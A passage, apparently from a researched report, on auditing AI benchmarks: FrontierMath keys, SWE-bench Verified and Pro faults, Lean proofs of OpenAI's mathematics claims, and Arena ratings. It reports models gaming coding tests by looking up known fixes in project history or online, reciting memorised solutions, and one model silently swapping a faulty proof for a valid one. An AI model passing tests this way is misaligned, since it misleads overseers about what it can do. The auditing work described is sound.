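Few systems have scores on both versions. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) gives two such pairs for Tier 4, taking the newer scores from LM Council, a secondary leaderboard. Its figures call for some caution because Digital Applied is a consultancy that sells model evaluations, and its article wrongly applies Epoch's old ImageNet comparison to the 42%. One of its figures has better support, since *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper on Google's system of that name, reports 23 passes out of 48 on version 1. Epoch staff entered the problems themselves, and the paper confirms that the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them.

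| System | Tier 4, version 1 | Tier 4, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | 75.6% (31 of 41) |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 72.5% (29 of 40) |

Except for 23 of 48, the counts in brackets are the whole numbers that fit the percentages. Version 2 has 41 private Tier 4 problems, and one of GPT-5.5's runs may not have been scored.

The two systems stayed in the same order, but the gap shrank from 12.5 points to about 3, well within the margin of error on 41 problems. In its version 1 test, Google's system also ran without the usual cap on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so the two systems were never tested under equal conditions.

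The corrections probably don't explain all of GPT-5.5's near-doubling, though Digital Applied attributes it mostly to them. GPT-5.5 went from 17 passes to 29, a gain of 12. Removing seven problems cannot add a pass, and Epoch corrected exactly 12 problems in Tier 4. The corrections could explain the whole gain only if each one turned a fail into a pass and the model lost no passes elsewhere. More probably, the second run also differed in luck or settings. Google's system gained 8 passes, which the corrections could more easily explain.

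The old errors also affected which problems people thought models couldn't solve. In October 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch reported in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Some of the remaining problems must have looked hard because their stored answers were wrong.

### Errors that cost points and errors that give them away

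The January fixes whose effect Epoch reported all raised scores, and so did version 2 as a whole. One might suspect the method, because the circularity objection that arose with MMLU also applies here. If a reviewing model makes the same mistake as the problem's author, it won't flag the error.

FrontierMath's format offers a more innocent explanation for the pattern, however. A model that guesses on a four-option question with a wrong answer key will match the key about a quarter of the time, but it will almost never match a wrong key that is a twelve-digit number. Nearly every wrong key in FrontierMath therefore lowers scores, so even an impartial audit would have raised them.

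This leaves a narrower class of errors, in which the author and the models make the same mistake. Epoch AI mentions an author who thinks models fail his problem because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. When he met the problem in his own research, he had to try to prove it, and found that the truth was more subtle. If he had made the same assumption, the answer key would contain the models' wrong answer. The models would pass, and a reviewing model would probably approve the key. A rise in scores doesn't show how many such problems remain.

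A blind random check, like the one on CyberGym's labels, could find some of them. It would take hours or days per problem, and Epoch has not reported doing it for version 2. Epoch also does not say whether any corrected key began as a reviewing model's own answer. If some did, that model and closely related models would have an advantage on those problems.

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

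The case for secrecy is strong. If Epoch had published the answers in 2024, a high score in 2026 might have meant only that the model had read them, and nobody could have compared the held-out problems with the others. But secrecy also let errors in two-fifths of the set last for up to a year and a half. Only Epoch and OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems. Anthropic and Google saw a failed problem only as part of a lower score, and they could not check whether the answer key was wrong.

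Publishing a problem lets anyone check it without permission, but does not guarantee that anyone will. One of the first public examples contained a formula that made no sense as printed, and about four months passed before a reader pointed it out and Epoch fixed it.

Outsiders can't see the problems, but they can read Epoch AI's notes, which are unusually candid. On the old version's page, which is still online with its scores and changelog, Epoch discloses that xAI paid for the evaluation of Grok 4, and that 8 of the model's 48 Tier 4 runs had connection errors and mostly counted as failures. For Gemini 3 Pro, 3 of 48 runs never finished and counted as wrong, so its reported 19% could have been as high as 25%. Readers can check that calculation, but without the problems they can't check the 135 corrections in the same way.

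Epoch could make its corrections easier to check while keeping the test private. The 12 removed problems no longer count towards any score, so publishing them with their faulty solutions would do little harm, though OpenAI would have to agree for those it owns. Epoch could also publish a table that omits the problem text but lists the kind of error in each case (a wrong key, an ambiguous statement, a faulty grader) and each model's grade before and after the correction. It could also ask outside mathematicians to inspect a sample under the same confidentiality terms that its contributors signed.

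High scores now also provide an indirect check on the benchmark. Epoch AI reported that Fable 5 scored 88% on version 2 of Tier 4, or 36 of the 41 private problems. On version 1, a perfect model would have scored about 62% if it had been marked wrong on all 19 faulty problems, so part of the rise from version 1's scores may come from the corrections.

If many of the keys in version 2 were still wrong in a way that lowers scores, Fable 5 could not have matched 36 of them. Anthropic has no access to the solutions, so where the answer is a long number, a match is good evidence that the key is right. A match cannot rule out a mistake that Fable 5 shares with the problem's author or with the models that reviewed the set, and the keys to the five problems it failed are still in doubt. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a newer collection that replaces secret answers with public,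 unsolved problems whose proofs a program can check.

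## SWE-bench, coding tests audited by a company they rank

The answer to a FrontierMath problem is usually a number or a formula. The answer key for a coding test is a program that runs the model's code and checks what it does, so the key can be wrong in many more ways. SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known coding test, and its successors are SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Anyone can inspect the tasks in Verified and the public part of Pro because they come from open-source projects, but OpenAI, whose models these tests rank, has done much of the inspection.

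### From a bug fix to a graded task

Open-source developers track bugs on GitHub, a site that hosts code. Someone reports a bug in a post called an issue, and a developer responds with a pull request, a set of edits that usually includes tests (short programs that check the new behaviour). Each SWE-bench task starts from an issue that developers resolved this way in one of 12 Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the grading. The model receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and it has to edit the code. A grading program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen, and the edited code has to pass both. The fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix, check that the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after that fix, check that the model has broken nothing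 else.

The developer wrote those tests to check one particular fix, and they can reject a different fix that works just as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue is a request for type hints to appear in the tool's diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the developer chose that doesn't appear in the issue. A working solution that uses another name fails with an import error. In a second example, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs and the tests cover all of them, but the task describes only one.

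Tests can also check too little. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the model must add a cache, a store for results that a program may need again. The tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything would pass.

### The human review of 2024

In August 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that had passed human review. OpenAI had hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 tasks drawn at random from the original benchmark. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was, and again on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or more was enough to remove a task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. From the roughly 540 that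 remained, OpenAI took as many of the harder tasks as it could and filled the remaining places at random.

GPT-4o's score with the best available scaffold rose from 16% on the original test to 33.2% on Verified. The rise could have come from Verified having easier tasks, so OpenAI compared scores on tasks in the same difficulty band and found that they still rose.

The two rating scales covered only faults that make a model look worse than it is. A developer who noticed that a test was too easy to pass could report it only in a free-form note. OpenAI said openly that it was concerned SWE-bench understated what models could do. It used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, where underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it.

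### What the failures of one model revealed

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI asked whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

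That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in the whole test. By OpenAI's percentages, about 49 had tests that required details of the developer's own code, 26 had tests for things the description left out, and 7 had other faults. All 82 had passed the strict rule of 2024, including the pylint task, in which three developers had each seen nothing seriously wrong. It is hard to notice that a test depends on an arbitrary name until somebody writes a good solution that uses another one.

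The 16.4% is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Since o3 passed those tasks consistently, their tests can't have rejected its solutions very often, but they may have accepted bad ones, which an audit of failures alone would miss. Some bad solutions do pass. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues that found insufficient tests in 5.2% of Verified's tasks. The research organisation METR asked project maintainers to judge patches (sets of code edits) that had passed. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. That figure overstates how many patches passed wrongly, since maintainers can reject working code for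 other reasons, such as style.

Faulty tests also helped OpenAI find contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning text included the detail that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. An outsider with only the finished patch would have seen an ordinary pass. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each reproduced details of some original fixes. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible without such knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, which is 2.7 points above the record at the time.

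OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Epoch AI, which has no model on the leaderboard, called Verified's error rate "relatively low" in one article but labels the test "Flawed" on its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built SWE-Bench Pro from 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. The tasks tend to need longer code changes, and people added written requirements to each description so that the hidden tests would be fair. At launch in September 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reported scores of about 23% for the best models and described the test as resistant to contamination. Eight months later, the best score on the public set was 80.3%.

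OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of the public set. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Those 286 then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, checked each task several times, running the tests and searching the project's code to see whether a reasonable programmer could have inferred the details missing from the instructions. A researcher then gave the verdict. This review found 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

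The two reviews also sorted the faults into categories, and the engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. This figure measures agreement on why tasks were broken, and engineers could choose several categories per task, which makes some overlap more likely. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports it as agreement between the two sides in 74% of cases, which makes it sound like agreement on whether tasks were broken. The largest difference was over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the public set and the agents in 4.1%.

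OpenAI's published estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken, a figure between its two counts. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate treats all of them as sound. If *b* is the number of broken tasks among the flagged ones and *u* is the unknown share of broken tasks among the rest, then

share broken = (*b* + 445*u*) / 731

If none of the unflagged tasks are broken (*u* = 0), this gives OpenAI's 27.4% and 34.1%. If one in ten were broken, both figures would rise by about six points. The filter probably misses some tests that check too little, because it examines only failures and models pass these tests.

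Outsiders had complained about Pro earlier. One programmer posted an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks a day after OpenAI first recommended Pro. He used Claude to judge them and reported that the tests were often too lenient and that in one task they required the opposite of what the description asked for. Another outsider says that he audited the whole public set, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported this in Pro's GitHub repository but never got a reply. Both accounts are self-reported. Dan and colleagues cite two complaints in that repository about a different fault, the first from 2025. The project history supplied with the tasks still contained the later commit with the fix.

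### Passes obtained by looking up the fix

That leak matters because an agent with a command line can search the history, or the web, for the original solution. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the coding company Cursor checked for this in June 2026. An AI auditor read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on all 731 public tasks without knowing which runs had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful runs the model had retrieved the known fix. Usually the model had found the pull request or the corrected file online, and in 9% of all runs it had searched the project's history.

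Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the test again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop on Pro in the study, while Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

A score of 87.1% is about 637 passes, and Opus 4.8 had looked up the solution in 63% of them, or about 400. Yet the drop in score was only about 100 tasks, which suggests that the model could have solved about three-quarters of the tasks it looked up. Dan and colleagues found something similar with a model that copied the reference solution on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them (68%). The fail-to-pass tests had graded all the copied patches correctly, so the dispute is over which runs should count, as it is for the rule-breaking runs in METR's tests.

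Cursor sells a model that competes with Claude, and its post promotes CursorBench, its own test built from private code. Jain gives no error rate for the AI auditor, so readers have to trust Cursor for the 63% figure, though the rerun doesn't depend on the auditor's judgment. Publishing the worst result for its own model also makes Cursor's account more credible.

### Scale AI's repairs

Scale responded with a new version in October 2026. Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale and Reflection AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, leaving 642. They cite OpenAI's 30% estimate without disputing it.

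| Main fault | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests check something the instructions leave out | 119 | 22 | Correct fixes fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct fixes fail |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 | Correct fixes fail |
| Instructions give the solution away | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Incomplete fixes pass |
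| Other | 15 | 6 | |
| Total | 391 | 89 | |

The 480 tasks are two-thirds of the public set, compared with OpenAI's 30%. But more than half of the 480 had faults in the grading set-up, which OpenAI's four main categories don't cover. Faults in the instructions or the tests account for 212 tasks, or 29% of the public set. That is close to OpenAI's figure, though many of the repairs were short additions to the instructions, and it isn't clear that the two companies faulted the same tasks.

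The procedure was stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. After early rounds of repair, AI audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours reviewing every flag and citing the file and line for each verdict. They found no fault in 45 of the flagged tasks. They corrected the instructions and left the existing tests unchanged, since a test rewritten to fit the instructions might measure something else. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the new instructions. The repair went into the new version only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Passing is good evidence that a competent person can complete the task from the instructions alone.

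It is much weaker evidence about tests that are too lenient, because a correct solution also passes a lenient test. The engineers wrote no new tests, so they had to remove 33 of the 34 tasks with this fault.

Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the new version, failing four tasks, and the best systems together have solved every task. Some of the audits relied on runs by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so auditors were more likely to find faults that lowered those two models' scores. The effect on the ranking looks small, since Kimi K3, which was not used in those runs, scored 97.5%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.5%. Neither company audited the 1,134 tasks outside the public set.

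### AI agents as auditors

OpenAI and Scale both used AI agents to find suspicious tasks, then had people judge them. Two research groups have built general tools for finding such tasks and measured how often the tools are right.

Wang and colleagues call their auditing tool Auto Benchmark Audit. One agent downloads a test and rearranges its files into a standard layout. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the main study, reads one task at a time and looks for faults in the instructions, the environment and the grading. It rates each fault as minor or major (a major one makes the task unsolvable), cites the file that shows it and suggests a repair. In a second mode, it also reads transcripts of models attempting the task.

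Across 168 benchmarks and 34,285 tasks, the tool reported major faults in 25.7% of tasks. The rate was 14.1% for coding tests and above 40% for medical and safety tests. People who checked 56 of the major findings by hand confirmed 73% outright, or 91% counting those that were partly right. On SWE-bench Verified, where the tool had read transcripts, they confirmed 23 of 25. The 25.7% figure therefore probably somewhat overstates the rate of real faults, unless the tool also missed many.

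To see how much the tool misses, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had proposed independently. In this comparison the tool ran on the older Opus 4.6, and it found 14 of the 21 faults and part of three more. Removing the tasks it flagged raised average scores on Verified by 9.9%. Any auditor who reads failed runs and then removes tasks would be expected to raise the average somewhat, because the failures on those tasks no longer count. Wang and colleagues report testing whether agents' failures were driving the extra findings, and they conclude that they were not.

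*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which works from a single long prompt. A model receives a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and environment, and looks for places where they disagree. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis problems, the instructions name a file of heart recordings taken at 1,000 readings per second, but the reference solution opens one taken at 100. Several rounds of human review had missed this mismatch. ScienceAgentBench's makers confirmed it and 11 other faults.

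A separate trial used 50 biology tasks in which experts had already corrected 24 faults. Claude Opus 4.6, the best single model, identified 13 exactly. Five models together identified 20 for under $15, but they produced 383 findings between them, many of them duplicates, so human review is still the main expense. The experts' corrections came from Phylo, a company where several of BenchGuard's developers work, though Tu and colleagues say the corrections were made independently of the tool. In one task, all five models flagged that the reference solution drops two samples that the instructions never mention, which the experts had left uncorrected. Tu and colleagues have not yet tried BenchGuard on tasks like those in SWE-bench.

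### An auditor with a stake in the result

OpenAI had something to gain from SWE-bench Pro's decline. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro in its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied solutions. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. After the change, Codex's index score rose from 65 to 76, putting it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. OpenAI published its audit, which found Pro broken, a few weeks later.

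Other facts suggest that OpenAI's verdict was not self-serving. OpenAI had helped make Verified, and it publicly retracted its own recommendation of Pro after five months. The best support for the verdict comes from Scale, which owns Pro and had reason to defend it, but changed more tasks than OpenAI had called broken.

It is also hard to see who else would have paid for the work. The February audit took at least 828 individual reviews (six engineers on each of 138 tasks) and the July audit 1,430. The work also included 64 runs of o3 on every task in Verified. The outsider who says he audited all of Pro had none of these resources. Organisations with no model to promote have made smaller contributions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, runs every model on Pro with the same scaffold, and *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* mentions faults that CAIS found and fixed in the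 testing software.

OpenAI's interest probably affected where it looked more than what it concluded. Anyone can open the pylint tests and see that they import `get_annotation`, so a false verdict on a named task would be easy to expose. But a company gains little from finding passes its own models did not deserve, and OpenAI chose its 138 tasks based on its own model's failures. In 2024 it released the developers' ratings for all 1,699 tasks. It does not appear to have done the same for the 82 tasks in Verified or the 249 in Pro, so Scale and rival companies can contest only the examples it explained.

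A random sample would have dealt with much of this for little extra work. If OpenAI's engineers had also read 60 of the 445 unflagged tasks and found nothing wrong, then almost certainly fewer than 5% of the 445 would be broken, so the 30% estimate would be too low by at most about three points.

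## Mathematical proofs checked by software

Mathematicians have a stricter automatic check than the hidden tests in SWE-bench, which can pass a bad fix or fail a good one. They can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Epoch AI grades a test called FrontierMath Erdős this way, and OpenAI pointed to Lean in autumn 2026 when it announced solutions to some of the best-known problems in mathematics. Critics have mostly accepted that the formal proofs are valid, but they ask whether the theorem in the code is the one announced and whether its proof is the one in the paper.

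### What Lean certifies

A Lean file contains definitions, a theorem that uses them, and a proof. Lean's kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, theorems it has already checked, and a few axioms, which are assumptions accepted without proof. The kernel rejects a formal proof that has a wrong sign in a step that matters, but it has no information about what the author meant to say.

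An invented example shows how much can go wrong. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. To state it in Lean, an author might define a prime as a number *n* above 1 whose every divisor *d* satisfies *d* = 1 or *d* = *n*. Suppose the author types "1 ≤ d" where "d = 1" should stand:

```
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  1 < n ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ n → 1 ≤ d ∨ d = n

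theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) (big : 2 < n) :
  ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n
```

Every divisor of a positive number is at least 1, so under this definition every number above 1 is prime, including 4 and 100. The theorem is trivial to prove, because *p* = 2 and *q* = *n* − 2 always work. Lean would accept that proof, since the theorem as written is true. Only a reader who knows what a prime is would notice that the theorem isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

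The original wording of a problem can also be unclear. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes an earlier project that ran a proof-finding agent on 353 formal statements of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but it unambiguously solved only four of those problems. One of the others, problem 741, asks about the "density" of a set, which can be read in several ways. The agent disproved the conjecture on one reading and proved it on another, and a third is still open. Lean can check each of those proofs, but somebody has to decide which reading Erdős intended.

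### Sixty-eight open problems

FrontierMath Erdős has 68 conjectures, all open as of August 2026. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still unsolved. He looked for problems that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them, and he calls the choice "very personal and subjective". Seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), a favourite topic of his. His choice of problems affects what a score on the test means, but not whether each answer is graded correctly.

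The problems are unsolved, so they have no ordinary answer key. A model must instead prove the conjecture or its negation in Lean, and the formal statement serves as the key. Fifty of the 68 statements come from Formal Conjectures, an open-source library that Google DeepMind maintains. Where the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that represented it best. An AI system drafted the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them. Epoch AI said at the launch that its staff "are not Lean experts", that the 18 might contain errors, and that it was looking for more expert reviewers. Unlike the private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 4, the statements are public, so anyone can check them.

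A separate program, Comparator, guards against cheating by comparing a model's submission with a trusted copy of the statement. It rejects any submission that changes the conjecture or a definition the conjecture depends on, uses extra axioms, or leaves steps unfinished. It also runs the whole proof through the kernel again somewhere the model cannot reach. Comparator would catch a model that slipped the false definition of a prime into its own file, but it would not catch the same error in the trusted copy.

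Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 and proved problem 126, for a score of 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, which Epoch reports separately from the score, Astra solved three more.

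The many failures are some evidence that the formal statements are sound. A slip like the one in the Goldbach example makes a conjecture trivially true or trivially false, and a strong model would probably find the trivial proof for a few dollars. Bloom has written informal accounts of the arguments for the five conjectures that Astra did resolve, which would have had a good chance of revealing any mismatch with the original problems. An error that turned one hard problem into a different hard problem could still go unnoticed.

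The score depended on cost as well as on Lean's check. During the benchmark run, Astra also disproved problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software calculated its costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, about half the real ones. At the real prices the disproof cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. With it, the score would have been 3 out of 68, or 4.4%. They admit that the correction is imperfect, because Astra's budget display still showed about $140 left when it had really spent $300, and it might have worked differently if it had seen the true figure.

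A fail is much weaker evidence than a pass, because a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before translating it into Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem in May 2026, its proof in words took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the standard library lacked. Human graders avoid this problem, but they have to repeat their work for every new model. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests models on unpublished research problems, thirty expert referees marked 39 written proofs, with two or three referees for each. They could ask for revisions to a flawed proof, as a journal does.

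### A Navier–Stokes proof that differs from its paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether their solutions always stay smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, Quanta Magazine reports, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had found a solution that "blows up". According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the proof took about 88 hours and the Lean version another 17. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes OpenAI as claiming that it established two of the statements in the official description of the problem. OpenAI added that it would not claim the prize.

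OpenAI published a paper and a set of Lean files, which it described as formalising the paper's results. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they diverge. One step concerns the size of a function N⁻¹F that solves an equation with source *F*. If ‖·‖ₘ measures the size of a function together with its first *m* derivatives, then

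- the paper has ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- the Lean code has ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The Lean bound requires control of one more derivative of *F* than the paper's bound, so it is weaker and does not prove the paper's bound. In a later step, about the fluid's pressure, the Lean bound includes a quantity that the paper's bound does not, and it is proved by a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues think such mismatches are to be expected, because the AI system's code only has to compile. They illustrate this with a simple theorem, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to translate that proof into Lean. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1, while p(0) = 1. Astra instead returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's approval of that proof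 is not evidence that the original proof is correct.

Bastounis and colleagues say that OpenAI's paper needs the same peer review as any other, but they do not claim that it is wrong. They also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a problem that no computer program can solve in every case. This result concerns the worst case, and they could still compare one paper with one set of files by hand, with Astra's help.

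OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Anders Hansen, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, so the two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. If there are two proofs, Lean has checked one, and mathematicians who want to learn from the paper still have to check the other themselves.

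### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results, and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company's model wrote a Lean proof for each. Lean could not check whether the results credited earlier work, and Scientific American reported that experts thought two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

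OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, had 722 manuscripts on 372 families of results, and most had no Lean proof. *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results were formalised. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that 300 of 719 manuscripts were formalised, which leaves 419 that people have to check by reading. OpenAI called the collection raw research data and warned that the unformalised results might contain errors.

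OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements. Dan Roberts, a research lead at OpenAI, confirmed the withdrawals on X, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae, drawing on Scientific American, credits outside experts, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit.

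Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release. The true error rate is probably higher, since nobody could have read more than a fraction of the texts in a day. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Readers who see only the successes cannot work out how often the model succeeds on a given kind of problem. FrontierMath Erdős measures that rate by fixing its list of problems in advance.

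### Five physicists and a million lines of code

OpenAI did not publish its next proof at once. On 26 October it announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize problem on this theory asks mathematicians to show that it is rigorously sound, or "exists", and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the existence part. It had finished the Lean version on 16 October, according to the announcement as quoted by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2026) in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. But it gave the 1,147-page written proof to five physicists, led by David Gross, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. A group of mathematicians advising OpenAI on such releases called for immediate publication.

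On 10 November the committee declared itself satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They published the code but held back the written proof, which they said they did "not claim to fully understand". They gave way to criticism and released it about a month after the announcement. Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* describes their assessments as mainly a check that the Lean theorem agrees with the claims stated in words.

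That is a sensible way to divide the work, because no committee could check a million lines as reliably as the kernel does. But the result then depends on the comparison between code and claim, and Woit disputes the claim. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official description of the problem, in which Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten write "We specifically exclude weak-existence (compactness)" unless the solver also establishes properties of the resulting theory. Roughly, a proof of weak existence shows that a series of approximations has some limit but reveals little about what the limit is like. Woit argues that OpenAI has proved only weak existence. He also objects that the "completion of the Standard Model" in the same announcement has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model of particle physics requires.

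Woit is a hostile critic, and eminent experts are on the other side. Jaffe sits on the committee, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone", though it could be one without meeting the official terms. But other specialists can judge Woit's objection, because it rests on a published sentence and on code that anyone can open. Lean can't settle the dispute, because both sides could accept every line of the formal proof and still disagree about whether its theorem solves the prize problem.

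The amount of human judgement still needed depends mostly on the definitions. The conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős are short and rely largely on definitions from Lean's shared library, so a specialist can compare each conjecture's wording with its code fairly quickly. A formal account of a quantum field theory needs many more definitions, and an error in any of them could change the theorem. Epoch fixed its statements before any model had solved them, so no one could adjust a statement to fit a proof. OpenAI could do the same with its next claim of this kind by publishing the formal statement and its definitions for specialists to examine while the model is still working on the proof.

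## Public votes on chatbot answers

Arena is a website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. Visitors compare two answers and vote for the one they prefer, without an answer key or a proof checker. The site started in 2023 as a UC Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena, then became a company named LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in 2026. Arena reported that visitors had cast more than 82 million votes by June 2026. AI companies quote their rank when they launch a model, so they have good reason to care about the results.

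### From votes to ratings

A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Raw win rates would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also rates players in sports and online games. It gives each model *i* a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

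A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. On the usual 400-point scale, a model with rating *R* has strength 10^(R/400), which turns the formula into

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

If model *i* is 100 points ahead, its predicted chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. A 10-point lead gives it only a 51.4% chance. This is the Rasch formula from the MMLU audits with a rival model in place of the test item, and it also gives each model a single ability value. Two models that have never been paired can be compared through opponents they share.

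### What counts as a wrong vote

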